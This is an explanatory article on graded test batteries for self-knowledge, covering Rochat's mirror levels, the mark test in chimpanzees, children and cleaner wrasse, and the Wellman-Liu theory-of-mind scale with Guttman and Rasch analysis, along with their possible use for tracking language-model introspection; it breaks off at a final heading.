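# Developmental test batteries for tracking self-knowledge as language models grow

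## What a ladder of self-knowledge is

Developmental psychologists track the growth of a child's abilities with sets of tests ordered by difficulty, each test meant to mark one step. Such a set is a graded battery, or *ladder*, and each test or group of equivalent tests in it is a *rung*. Some ladders concern self-knowledge, meaning correct information that a system has about what it is, what it knows, how it tends to act, and what is going on inside it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer questions about themselves, sometimes correctly. Could the tests that track a child's self-knowledge also track a language model's, as models get larger?

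### Four abilities with one name

"Self-knowledge" covers at least four abilities. *Recognizing oneself* is what a toddler does when she recognizes her own face in a mirror; the closest equivalent in a model is identifying text that it wrote. *Knowing what one knows* is the ability a child shows when she admits she doesn't know what is in a closed box, or a model shows when it assigns a low probability to an answer that turns out to be wrong. *Knowing what one would do* means predicting one's own choices. *Reporting a current internal state* means describing it accurately, such as correctly saying that one is hungry.

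Researchers have looked for all four in language models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier work on models that estimate their own knowledge, predict their own behavior and recognize their own outputs, and then tests models' reports of their internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that knew one of its own tendencies. After further training on examples of insecure code, it could state that the code it writes is insecure, though nobody had taught it to say so.

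The four abilities need not grow together. In Lindsey's experiments, the most capable models did best at reporting internal states. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models lack accurate knowledge of their own dispositions, and gives the plausible reason that nothing in their training selects for it. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of self-prediction, reproducing the answer one would give to a single question and describing how often one would agree across a family of questions. On a ladder that mixed these abilities, models could improve at one without improving at another.

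None of the four settles whether a system has subjective experience. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system may monitor itself accurately without having any, and Lindsey explicitly sets the question aside.

### Privileged access

You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behavior, and other people can't know it that way. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain what philosophers call *privileged access*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* entry, the term can mean either that beliefs about one's own mind are especially secure or that one reaches them by a method no one else can use. The useful definition for testing machines is comparative: a system has privileged access when it has information about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks.

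Researchers disagree about how much weight this deserves. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition on which a model introspects if it describes an internal state correctly and the state helped cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly announces a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have made the same report. They instead require the process that produces a report to be more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less.

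Their experiment tested whether models could judge their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text, and no better than chance. This is good evidence that the answers came from the style of the sentence, but weaker evidence about introspection in general, because temperature acts on a model's output after the network has finished computing, so the network is unlikely to have access to it. Results on privileged access are mixed across other tests, according to the summary in *Agentic Large Language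 Models* (2026).

Plenty of real self-knowledge involves no privileged access. For example, a child knows her birthday because somebody told her. The definition of each rung therefore has to state whether the rung requires correct information about the system or information that only the system could have.

### Rochat's levels

In *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, Rochat (2003) defined a ladder by how an individual interprets what they see in a mirror. His example is a child who has a yellow sticker on their forehead and didn't notice it being put there.

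| Level | In front of the mirror | Age Rochat gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Confusion | Takes the reflection for more of the surrounding world, like a bird flying into the glass | None: newborns are already past it |
| 1. Differentiation | Picks up that the movements in the mirror match felt movements perfectly | Birth |
| 2. Situation | Explores how the image "out there" relates to the felt body | End of the second month |
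| 3. Identification | Reaches for the sticker on its own forehead | 18 months |
| 4. Permanence | Recognizes itself beyond the mirror, in older pictures and films | About 3 years |
| 5. Self-consciousness | Considers how it appears to other people | 4 to 5 years |

Rochat's evidence for the two lowest levels of self-awareness comes from studies of young infants that don't use mirrors. For differentiation, he relies on the rooting reflex, in which newborns turn their heads toward a touch on the cheek. Day-old infants rooted more to an experimenter's finger than to their own hand. For situation, he cites six-week-olds who copied the direction in which an adult stuck out her tongue, and a study in which a pacifier produced sounds. Two-month-olds, but not newborns, sucked differently depending on whether the pitch followed the pressure of their mouths or varied at random. By four to six months,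 infants' decisions to reach for an object depended on how well they could sit, and they reached less with weights on their wrists.

The evidence for identification is the sticker test, which psychologists call the mark test. For permanence, Rochat cites the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's work with video. Children aged three and under reached for a sticker on their heads while watching themselves live, but not while watching a recording made three minutes earlier. One three-year-old correctly named herself and the sticker, then asked why the girl on the screen was wearing her shirt. Most children called the figure "me" instead of using their own name only from age four.

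The top level is the least secure. Rochat dates it to when children understand that another person can hold a false belief, reasoning that a child who understands this must also understand that her own belief is the right one. But he also treats embarrassment in front of a mirror as an early sign of concern with how others see one, and that embarrassment appears at two or three, no later than permanence. He concedes that the link between this embarrassment and the later understanding of false beliefs "remains for the most part a mystery".

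Rochat assembled the ladder from ages reported in separate studies, in which different children did different tasks. He never gave one group all the tests. He also doesn't think people leave the lower levels behind. An adult startled by her own reflection, for example, briefly returns to the level of confusion.

Rochat calls levels 0 to 2 implicit and levels 3 to 5 explicit. On his account, children show a sense of self only in perception and action until the middle of their second year. At five or six months, for example, infants look longer at a film of another infant than at one of themselves. Rochat takes this to mean that they find their own face familiar but do not yet know whose it is. Tests are also divided into implicit and explicit. With *implicit measures*, researchers infer understanding from looking or other spontaneous behavior, and with *explicit measures*, they ask for an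 answer. The two distinctions do not always match, since Rochat counts reaching for the sticker as explicit self-awareness even though nobody has asked the child anything.

### What a ladder claims

Anyone who presents a ladder claims that its rungs measure one thing, that individuals climb them in a fixed order, and that the earlier rungs are needed for the later ones. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

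Rochat had only group averages, which show the tests that most children pass at a younger age. A fair number of children could still pass the tests in some other order. To find out how many do, researchers have to give every test to the same individuals and count those who pass a harder test but fail an easier one. Louis Guttman and Georg Rasch developed statistical methods that formalize this count.

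Legrain, Cleeremans and Destrebecqz (2010), in *Distinguishing three levels in explicit self-awareness*, tested Rochat's three explicit levels in children aged 22 to 32 months. The children took the mirror sticker test, then had to find themselves among four photographs of children, and finally among four photographs of animal masks, one of which they had worn a few days before. Of the 28 children in the published table, 26 passed the mirror test, 21 the photographs and 15 the masks, counting only those who were right on both attempts at the photographs. Twenty-six of the 28 had a pattern of passes and failures that fits this order.

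This is fair support for the step from photographs to masks, but almost none for the mirror step. Only two children failed the mirror task, so only two could have shown whether the later rungs require it. One of them passed the mask task, though this may have been luck, since guessing gets both attempts right one time in sixteen. Success with the masks also did not rise reliably with age, as a developmental step should. And if the mask task measures Rochat's top level, many children reach that level before three, about two years earlier than he proposed. Legrain and colleagues grant that the tasks may get harder in general, though they argue against attention, language and memory as explanations. This makes it hard to claim that the rungs measure one thing, because a child's general ability can produce a tidy order across tests that have little else in common.

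Testing the same individuals repeatedly gives better evidence about order, because it shows when each ability arrives, but it cannot establish that a later ability depends on an earlier one. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, illustrate this with language skills rather than self-knowledge. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, from different random starting points and tested each on grammar and meaning every 100 training steps. The copies acquired the skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74, and on three sentence types 46 of the 48 matched the order found in children. However, 95 percent of the tests were already improving within the first 300 steps, including tests that the models would master last. The later skills developed alongside the earlier ones but more slowly, so they reached the pass mark later.

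The same experiment also showed that one rung measured the wrong thing. The models scored above chance on the hardest sentence type, but only because the verb often agrees with the nearest noun as well as with its subject. When the two nouns differed in number, the models no longer scored above chance.

Researchers can use an intervention to test whether one rung depends on another. They can teach some children the earlier ability and see whether the later one develops sooner than in children who weren't taught it. A reliable case of someone who has the later ability but lacks the earlier one would be direct evidence against such a dependence.

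### Model sizes, checkpoints and post-training

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Its *parameters* are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. *Model scale* means both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at one point during training.

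In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a family of models that suits developmental questions unusually well. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers can compare the eight finished models, as they would compare children of different ages, or compare the checkpoints of one model, as they would follow one child for years. The family also allows a kind of training study. When Biderman and colleagues reran the last part of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, measured gender bias fell.

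The comparison with ages is flawed because a small model never grows into a large one. How much this matters depends on whether models of different sizes develop alike. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and found the same phases in all of them. Predictions first follow how common a word is, then which words occur in pairs, then longer and longer sequences. That is encouraging, but it concerns only word prediction, and Biderman and colleagues found a difference between sizes. Almost halfway through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to answer better when the relevant terms were frequent in the training text, while smaller models largely never did.

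*Post-training* is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olmo 3* for a fully open family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The model first imitates example responses, then learns to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally earns rewards for correct solutions. They released checkpoints from every stage. Childhood has no close equivalent to post-training, which seriously complicates the study of self-knowledge because it teaches the model what to say about itself. Lindsey notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, its type of network, only because its training taught it the phrase.

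Post-training can also change a model's answers without changing the underlying information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' answers with the results of *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, much as an implicit measure bypasses what a child says. For statements containing a negation, the probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several models answered poorly until post-training fixed their answers. When the question was whether a person or an AI had written a text, post-training made the answers worse on average. Two commercial models that differ in size usually differ in post-training too, so a better score for the larger one cannot simply count as growth.

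Ladders for artificial systems already exist, though mostly as definitions. *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025) starts from Rochat's levels to describe a robot's sense of self. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) applies a human stage scale to models' written answers and puts Claude Opus 4.6 at stage 5 and GPT-5.4 at stage 4, without claiming that models pass through human stages. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) defines five "progressive levels" of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. In order, the levels are identifying itself as an AI, telling a test from real use, understanding its training, reasoning about its future, and predicting its own behavior. Whether models reach them in that order is an open question. The paper describes the second level as only emerging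 in current models, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites evidence that some models can already predict their own behavior better than other models can predict it, which is part of the fifth level.

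## The mirror mark test in children and animals

The psychologist Gordon Gallup devised the mark test in 1970 to find out whether chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors. Developmental psychologists adapted it for children within two years. This is the sticker test that marks the third of Rochat's levels. Researchers disagree about how to interpret two later results: a species of small fish has passed the test, and many children well past toddlerhood have not.

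### Gallup's chimpanzees

In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), Gallup describes leaving young wild-born chimpanzees alone with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would at another chimpanzee. By about the third day they were using the mirror to groom places they couldn't otherwise see and to pick food from between their teeth. This convinced Gallup that they recognized themselves, but he expected other scientists to doubt his impressions. So he anesthetized the chimpanzees (four, according to Live Science's *Which animals can recognize themselves in the mirror?*) and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear of each.

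Much of the procedure rules out other explanations. Gallup marked the chimpanzees while they were unconscious, using a dye he had tried on his own skin to make sure it had no smell or feel. When they woke, he counted how often they touched the marked spots with no mirror in the room. After he returned the mirror, they touched the spots more than 25 times as often, and some inspected or sniffed their fingers afterward. He also marked a few chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and treated the reflection as a stranger, so the first group had presumably learned during their ten days with the mirror that the reflection was their own.

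Macaques of three species failed the same test after up to three weeks with a mirror. Gallup later exposed one macaque to a mirror for more than 2,400 hours over five months, and the macaque showed no convincing sign of recognizing itself.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed another explanation for the chimpanzees' success. They may still have been groggy during the count without the mirror, and touched their faces more later because they were waking up. If so, the touches should have increased gradually and landed on unmarked skin too. Two findings rule out this explanation. In a 1997 experiment by Povinelli's group, which Gallup, Anderson and Shillito cite in *The Mirror Test*, chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively. Chimpanzees also tend to touch the marks most just after the mirror appears and then lose interest.

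### The test with infants

Beulah Amsterdam adapted the test for infants in 1972, putting rouge on their noses without using anesthetic. Gallup and colleagues consider her version less rigorous, and later researchers have added controls. In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, for example, a parent wiped the child's nose with a cloth that had lipstick hidden on it, out of sight of the mirror. The experimenter made sure the child looked into the mirror at least three times both before and after the wiping, so no child could fail just by not looking. None of the children touched their faces because of the wipe alone.

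Infants near the end of their first year mostly smile and babble at their reflection. In the second year, some become coy or avoid it. According to a review by Meltzoff (1990), several laboratories, including that of Michael Lewis and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn in 1979, found that infants begin to touch the mark at about 18 to 24 months. *How does the developing mind construct a self?* reports that about half of Western children pass by 18 months and nearly all by 24 months.

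### Children who leave the mark alone

These ages do not hold everywhere. *Cultural differences in self-awareness* (2012) reviews studies in which toddlers from Costa Rica passed earlier than Nso toddlers in Cameroon, and toddlers in German and Indian cities passed more often than those in rural India and Cameroon. Tanya Broesch, Rochat and colleagues found the most extreme results when they tested children aged 18 months to six years: in several non-Western places, hardly any touched the mark.

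These children may develop self-recognition later, or they may recognize themselves and do nothing about the mark. *Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers* (Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a delay. Of 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a rural farming community in Vanuatu, 29 percent passed. The youngest child to pass was 24 months old, and most passed by the end of their third year. Researchers who stop testing at 24 months in such a community will therefore find almost no passes and may wrongly conclude that the children lack the ability.

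A delay of about a year can't explain why some five-year-olds ignore the mark, though, and it's implausible that they don't recognize themselves. Broesch and colleagues suspected that their results reflect how much autonomy a culture encourages in children. Rochat has also argued, according to HuffPost, that the test measures concern with how one looks to other people. On that view, a child who recognizes herself but doesn't mind a spot on her face would fail. If he is right, his own ladder has a problem, because the test for level 3 would partly measure what he places at level 5.

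Petrović and colleagues also gave the children a control test with a mark on the leg, and recorded how often they showed embarrassment or groomed themselves at the mirror. Children who did well on the face test tended to do well on the leg test and to show more of both behaviors. The researchers take this as support for using the test across cultures, but the support is modest, since success on both tests and both behaviors may all become more common between 17 and 36 months.

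### Cleaner wrasse and magpies

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten of them a mirror. Seven attacked the reflection at first, then spent several days making odd movements in front of it, such as swimming upside down, before they stopped. To imitate a parasite, the researchers later injected brown gel under the throat skin of four fish. Three of the four scraped their throats on the floor or rocks of the tank, 37 times in all. None had done so before the injection, after an injection of transparent gel, or with the brown mark but no mirror.

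Kohda and colleagues concluded that the wrasse met the criteria of the test but that this did not make them self-aware. They asked why scraping should count as self-directed in a dolphin but not in a fish, and suggested that the test needs to be re-evaluated if nobody can give a reason that applies to all species.

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought he had such a reason. Gallup's chimpanzees couldn't feel their marks, but an injected mark may itch. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, de Waal (2019) points out that the transparent gel controlled for an itch alone, not for an itch combined with a visible spot. That combination matters in rhesus macaques, which fail the test with painted marks but use a mirror to groom around a surgical implant in their heads. He also noted that scraping is normal behavior for wrasse, whereas apes invent new behavior at a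 mirror. Gallup told *National Geographic* that the wrasse might be mistaking their reflection for another fish with a parasite on its throat, and scraping to alert it.

Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, ran new experiments to answer these objections:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Brown mark, fish used to mirrors | 14 of 14 scraped, only with the mirror |
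| Green or blue mark | None of 6 scraped; the same fish scraped a brown mark |
| Brown mark injected deeper | Fish scraped equally often with and without the mirror |
| Another marked fish behind glass, no mirror | None of 6 scraped |
| Mirror moved to the other end of the tank | None of 6 became aggressive again |
| Brown mark, fish new to mirrors | 5 of 9 scraped within two hours |

The results with glass count against Gallup's suggestion, because seeing a real fish with a parasite should have prompted the same alert. However, all six fish had already passed the mirror test. The results with colored marks show that feeling an injection and seeing a spot are not enough to make a wrasse respond. De Waal could still reply that the wrasse must both feel something and see a parasite.

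The result for fish new to mirrors is the most damaging to the claim of self-recognition. Five of nine scraped their marks within two hours. Wrasse normally fight their reflection for about the first three days, so it is hard to see how these fish could have recognized themselves so soon. Gallup's argument also relied on inexperienced chimpanzees ignoring their marks. The inexperienced wrasse did scrape much less than experienced ones, at 0.44 times an hour against 2.36. Kohda and colleagues concede that the result could support either side, and point out that Gallup tested only two inexperienced chimpanzees, for half an hour.

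*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda et al., 2023) reports that wrasse that had lived with a mirror stopped attacking photographs of themselves but still attacked photographs of strangers. In edited photographs, they tolerated their own face on a stranger's body but attacked a stranger's face on their own body, so they were responding to the face. The researchers concluded that wrasse have a mental image of their own face. But a fish that took its reflection for a harmless neighbor and got used to it would also tolerate that neighbor's photograph. Kohda's group had raised this possibility about the moved mirror a year earlier.

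Gallup has not changed his mind. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, accept only humans and some great apes as convincing cases.

The evidence for magpies has held up worse. In 2008 Helmut Prior and colleagues reported in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* that magpies had passed without training, though only two of five did. In *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems*, Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez (2014) repeated the design with jackdaws, which are also in the crow family, and raised doubts about using stickers as marks on birds. Soler's group later tested magpies and found no evidence of self-recognition.

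### Teaching the test

In 1981, Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to pass the mark test by pecking at marks on their own bodies. Gallup and colleagues compared this to teaching people the answers to an IQ test. They argued that if the pigeons had learned to recognize themselves, they should also have started using the mirror to preen, which nobody had taught them, but the pigeons did not do this. Other researchers have struggled to repeat the original result.

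A Chinese team did something similar with rhesus macaques in 2015. The monkeys sat facing a mirror while a laser projected a painful spot onto their faces, and they earned food for touching it. After thousands of trials, they touched painted marks that they could not feel. De Waal harshly criticizes such training and observes that the monkeys also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys, which suggests they had learned to touch marks in general.

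The macaques with head implants are more interesting because nobody had trained them to use the mirror on themselves. The researchers who studied them concluded that rhesus monkeys do recognize themselves, and that an ordinary dab of dye is too dull to make them look closely. De Waal proposes that the monkeys need to feel a mark as well as see it before they can connect the reflection to their own bodies. On either account, monkeys that fail the standard test have some of the abilities needed to pass it.

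Lisa Chinn, Jeffrey Lockman and colleagues have since given infants a kind of training, reported in *Tactile localization promotes infant self-recognition in the mirror-mark test* (2024) and described in The Sector's *That's me in the mirror!* When the children were about 14 months old, the researchers put small vibrating discs on their foreheads and cheeks. The children reached up to touch the discs, first without a mirror and then in front of one. A control group had the same sessions with mirrors but no discs. The researchers then gave every child the mark test each month until the child passed or reached 21 months. Children who had touched their faces more passed about two months earlier than is typical.

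This training also closely resembled the test. A child who reaches for a buzzing disc while watching herself in a mirror practices nearly the same response, except that she can feel the disc but not the mark. The two-month difference could therefore mean that practice helped build self-recognition, or that it helped children who already recognized themselves but had trouble finding a spot on their own faces. Lockman prefers the first explanation and calls exploring the body "the gateway to self-knowledge".

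The argument that Gallup and colleagues made against the pigeon results could help to show what practice with the discs changed. Children who pass the mark test are more likely to use personal pronouns and to show embarrassment, according to *How does the developing mind construct a self?* If practice made these behaviors appear earlier too, it would have changed more than reaching, but if only the touching came early, the children would have learned a skill that the test requires.

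### A concept of self, or a match between seen and felt movement

Gallup and colleagues think that anyone who passes the mirror test must already have a sense of self, because nobody can work out whose reflection it is without one. They also expect anyone with a sense of self to use it as a model of other minds, so those who fail the test should also be poor at inferring what others think. They cite autistic children, who have trouble with such inferences and recognize themselves in the mirror later than other children. As many as 30 percent of autistic children may not recognize themselves at all.

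Passing the mirror test is only loosely linked to understanding other minds. Kohda and colleagues note that children pass the test long before they understand that other people can hold false beliefs. They also cite adults with brain damage who cannot recognize themselves in a mirror but still understand other minds.

On the lean reading, a child or animal needs only to notice that the image moves exactly as it feels itself move, and then use the image to guide its hand. This explains why practice at touching the face should help. But detecting the match in movement can't be enough, since Rochat credits infants with doing so from birth. Knowing what one's face looks like isn't enough either, since *Development of visual self-recognition in infancy* (Bahrick, Moss and Fadil, 1996) found that three-month-olds could already tell their own face from another infant's. Infants therefore have both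 abilities for more than a year before they reach for the mark. Something else has to develop, and it could be a concept of self or something much more modest, such as the skill of reaching to a place on the body that one can see only in reflection.

Video can separate the two readings because a recording removes the match between the child's movements and the image's. In Povinelli's 1996 experiments, young children did not reach for the sticker when the video was delayed by three minutes. If they had passed the live version because they had a lasting idea of what they look like, the delay should have made little difference, so this result is good evidence for the lean reading of the live test.

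The delayed test also requires the child to realize that a sticker visible on her head in the recording must still be there. This may be harder than recognizing herself, because most of the toddlers in Legrain and colleagues' study could already pick themselves out of a set of photographs.

On average, children pass the mark test at a younger age than the delayed video test. Western samples can hardly show whether individual children follow that order because, as in Legrain and colleagues' study, too few children still fail the mark test. A community like the one in Vanuatu, where many children still fail it in their third year, would be a better place to look.

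### False negatives and false positives

A test produces a false negative when a subject that has the ability fails, and a false positive when one that lacks it passes. The most likely cause of false negatives is indifference to the mark. By Kohda and colleagues' count, only about 40 percent of 97 chimpanzees have passed, compared with 17 of 18 wrasse. The wrasse probably pass more often because a mark that looks like a parasite bothers them more, not because they have a stronger sense of self. If wrasse do recognize themselves, the six that ignored their green and blue marks were false negatives, and Kohda and colleagues would have recorded the species as failing if they had never tried brown ones.

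Researchers can check whether an animal is indifferent to marks by putting a second mark where it can see it directly. Gallup and colleagues report that monkeys touch marks on their wrists or bellies. In *Wild recognition*, wild baboons mouthed and licked marks they could see without a mirror. They also appeared to use the mirror to watch for dominant animals coming up behind them, yet they showed no sign of recognizing themselves. Their failure is therefore much stronger evidence of a lack of self-recognition than the failure of an animal tested only with a mark on its face.

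False positives often come from loose scoring. In 1995 Marc Hauser and colleagues dyed the white head tufts of cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, and counted longer looks into the mirror as evidence of self-recognition. Gallup and colleagues objected that a tamarin would also stare at an unfamiliar tamarin with purple hair, and that the monkeys never touched their dyed tufts on the videotapes. Hauser's team later failed to repeat the result.

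Some scoring rules for children carry a similar risk. *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* also counted a child as passing if she said "me" or her own name when an experimenter pointed at the reflection and asked who it was. Gallup remarked in 1977 that parents probably tell most children whose reflection they are looking at, so a child could give the right answer without having worked it out herself.

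Pass/fail scoring also hides differences among those who fail. A robin may repeatedly attack its reflection in a window. Capuchin monkeys also fail the mark test and don't recognize themselves, but they treat their reflection differently from a stranger. De Waal found that, from the first time they saw their reflection, females made about 38 times more eye contact with it than with an unfamiliar monkey.

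## The five-step theory-of-mind scale

Researchers have tested the five-step theory-of-mind scale far more thoroughly than Rochat's developmental ladder. *Theory of mind* is the understanding that people act on what they want, know, believe and feel. Henry Wellman and David Liu published the scale in 2004, in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, and other researchers have since translated it into dozens of languages, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind* entry. The tasks mostly test understanding of other people's minds, so a high score is not in itself evidence of self-knowledge. But the scale is a good example of how to check whether a set of tests forms a ladder.

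Wellman and Liu began with more than 40 earlier studies in which preschoolers had taken a false-belief task and one other task about mental states, according to Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter (2012), in *The Mind Behind the Message*. With those results as a guide, they gave seven tasks to 75 American children aged about three to six. Five of the seven make up the scale:

| Task | Story and question | Passed |
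|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | The child picks a carrot or a cookie as the better snack, then hears that Mr. Jones prefers the other. Which will he choose? | 95% |
| Diverse beliefs | The child guesses whether a cat is in the bushes or the garage, then hears that Linda, its owner, thinks it is in the other place. Where will Linda look? | 84% |
| Knowledge access | The child sees a toy dog in a plain drawer. Does Polly, who has never looked inside, know what is there? | 73% |
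| Contents false belief | The child sees that a Band-Aid box holds a toy pig. What does Peter, who has never looked inside, think is in it? | 59% |
| Real versus apparent emotion | Other children laugh at a boy, who hides his feelings so that they won't call him a baby. How does he feel, and how does he try to look? | 32% |

Later papers usually call the last task *hidden emotion*. All five tasks are explicit measures, so they cannot test the suggestion, from some studies of infants' looking, that infants already have some grasp of false beliefs.

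### How well the children fit the order

A set of tasks is a *Guttman scale* if everyone who passes a harder task also passes all the easier ones. Five tasks allow 32 patterns of passes and failures, and only six fit the scale: a child passes none, only the easiest, the easiest two, and so on up to all five. Sixty of the 75 children had one of these six patterns.

*Reproducibility* is the share of answers you could reconstruct knowing only how far up the scale each child got. By convention it should be at least .90. Wellman and Liu found .96, as you would expect if each of the 15 children who didn't fit the scale had one answer out of place (15 of 375 answers).

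This is less impressive than it looks, because reproducibility can be high by chance. Suppose 100 children take two unrelated tests, an easy one that 90 pass and a hard one that ten pass. Nine of the ten who pass the hard test will also pass the easy one, because nearly everybody does, and only one will fail it. Changing one answer out of 200 would make every child fit the expected order, so reproducibility is .995. If 50 children passed each test instead, about 25 would be out of order and reproducibility would be only about .875. Tests with very different pass rates therefore have high reproducibility even when they are unrelated.

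Bert Green's *index of consistency* corrects for this:

I = (observed reproducibility − chance reproducibility) / (1 − chance reproducibility)

Chance reproducibility is the reproducibility that unrelated tests with the same pass rates would produce. The index is 0 for unrelated tests and 1 for a perfect scale, and by convention it should be above .50. Wellman and Liu's value was .56. Their two figures imply that five unrelated tasks with these pass rates would have had a reproducibility of about .91, which is already above the conventional minimum for reproducibility. The children's answers were clearly more orderly than that, but the index is a much better measure of that order than the reproducibility of .96.

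### The Rasch model

Guttman's rule leaves no room for a lucky guess or a moment's inattention. Georg Rasch replaced it with a probability:

P = exp(a − d) / (1 + exp(a − d))

Here *a* is the child's ability, *d* is the task's difficulty, and P is the chance that the child passes. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half.

Hiller, Weber and Young (2014), in *The Validity and Scalability of the Theory-of-Mind Scale with Toddlers and Preschoolers*, estimated the difficulties from 68 Australian children aged two to five. They set contents false belief at 5.00, which is arbitrary because only differences matter, and got 0.86 for diverse desires, 2.61 for diverse beliefs, 3.61 for knowledge access and 5.12 for hidden emotion. A child with an ability of 3.61 has an even chance of passing knowledge access. On diverse beliefs, a − d is 1, exp(1) is about 2.72, and her chance of passing is 2.72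 / 3.72, or 73 percent. The same formula gives her a 94 percent chance on diverse desires, 20 percent on false belief and 18 percent on hidden emotion. Together, these probabilities give her about a 39 percent chance of passing a harder task while failing an easier one, even if the model fits her perfectly.

Hiller and colleagues found that data can therefore fit the Rasch model and still fail as a Guttman scale. All five tasks and all but one of the children fit the Rasch model. Guttman reproducibility was .93, but the index of consistency was only .41. The Guttman analysis probably failed because false belief and hidden emotion had similar difficulty estimates. They differed by only 0.12, less than half the standard error of either estimate, so children were unlikely to pass the two tasks in a fixed order. When the researchers dropped hidden emotion, the remaining four tasks met both Guttman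 criteria, with reproducibility of .96 and consistency of .60.

The Rasch model also estimates how far apart the tasks are in difficulty, and here two of them were almost equally difficult. It measures how well each task and each child fits the model, so researchers can identify any that don't. But it is less strict, and with only five tasks and 68 children, a task would have to fit quite badly before researchers noticed.

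### The concept or the way of asking

A task can be hard because its story is long or its question is confusing, regardless of the concept it is meant to test. Wellman and Liu tried to keep such differences small by telling every story briefly with pictures or toy figures. They also added control questions to check that the child had followed the story. In the drawer task, for example, the child must also say whether Polly saw inside, and a child who gets this wrong fails the task.

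They also built some tasks in pairs. Knowledge access and contents false belief both involve a closed container and someone who hasn't looked into it. The main difference is that the first asks whether that person knows what is inside, and the second asks what that person thinks is inside. Diverse beliefs is paired with *explicit false belief*, one of the two tasks left out of the final scale. In that task, the child hears that Scott's mittens are really in his backpack but that Scott thinks they are in the closet, and has to say where Scott will look for them. In both diverse beliefs and explicit false belief, the experimenter has just named the right answer, so a child could pass by repeating it. Yet far fewer children passed explicit false belief, where they knew that the belief was false. The explicit and contents false-belief tasks look quite different, but their pass rates were nearly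 equal. Together, these results are good evidence that the concept mattered more than the format.

Hiller and colleagues' results make the second comparison less convincing. Their children also took the Sally-Anne task, a standard test in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Twenty-nine of the 68 children passed, but only 11 passed the contents false-belief task. More children got the control question wrong in the contents task, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Among children who got the control question right, 48 percent passed Sally-Anne and 26 percent passed the contents task. Sally-Anne was also about as easy as knowledge access, which 28 children passed. If the researchers had used Sally-Anne on the scale instead of the contents task, the scale would have shown no step in difficulty from knowledge access to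 false belief.

Control questions can also make one task look harder than another. In Hiller and colleagues' study, only 44 children answered the control question for knowledge access correctly, compared with 66 for diverse beliefs. Among children who answered the relevant control question correctly, 64 percent passed knowledge access and 59 percent passed diverse beliefs, the reverse of the usual order. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 44 were older on average. Still, much of the apparent difficulty of knowledge access at this age seems to come from the control question. In Wellman and Liu's version, the right answer to both questions about Polly is "no", so a toddler biased toward answering "yes" would fail regardless of what she understood.

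The order in which children take the tasks can also affect the results. Kristen, Thoermer and colleagues (2006), in *Skalierung von “Theory of Mind“-Aufgaben*, gave a German translation to 107 children aged three to five and confirmed the sequence. But the children passed more tasks, and fit the scale better, when the tasks went from easy to hard than when the order was arbitrary. Wellman and Liu had found no such effect. Children may learn from the easy tasks what sort of answer the experimenter wants, or an early failure may discourage them. Some of the good fit may therefore come from the testing session. Hiller and colleagues always went from easiest to hardest, so their results may be somewhat inflated.

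### Perner's objection

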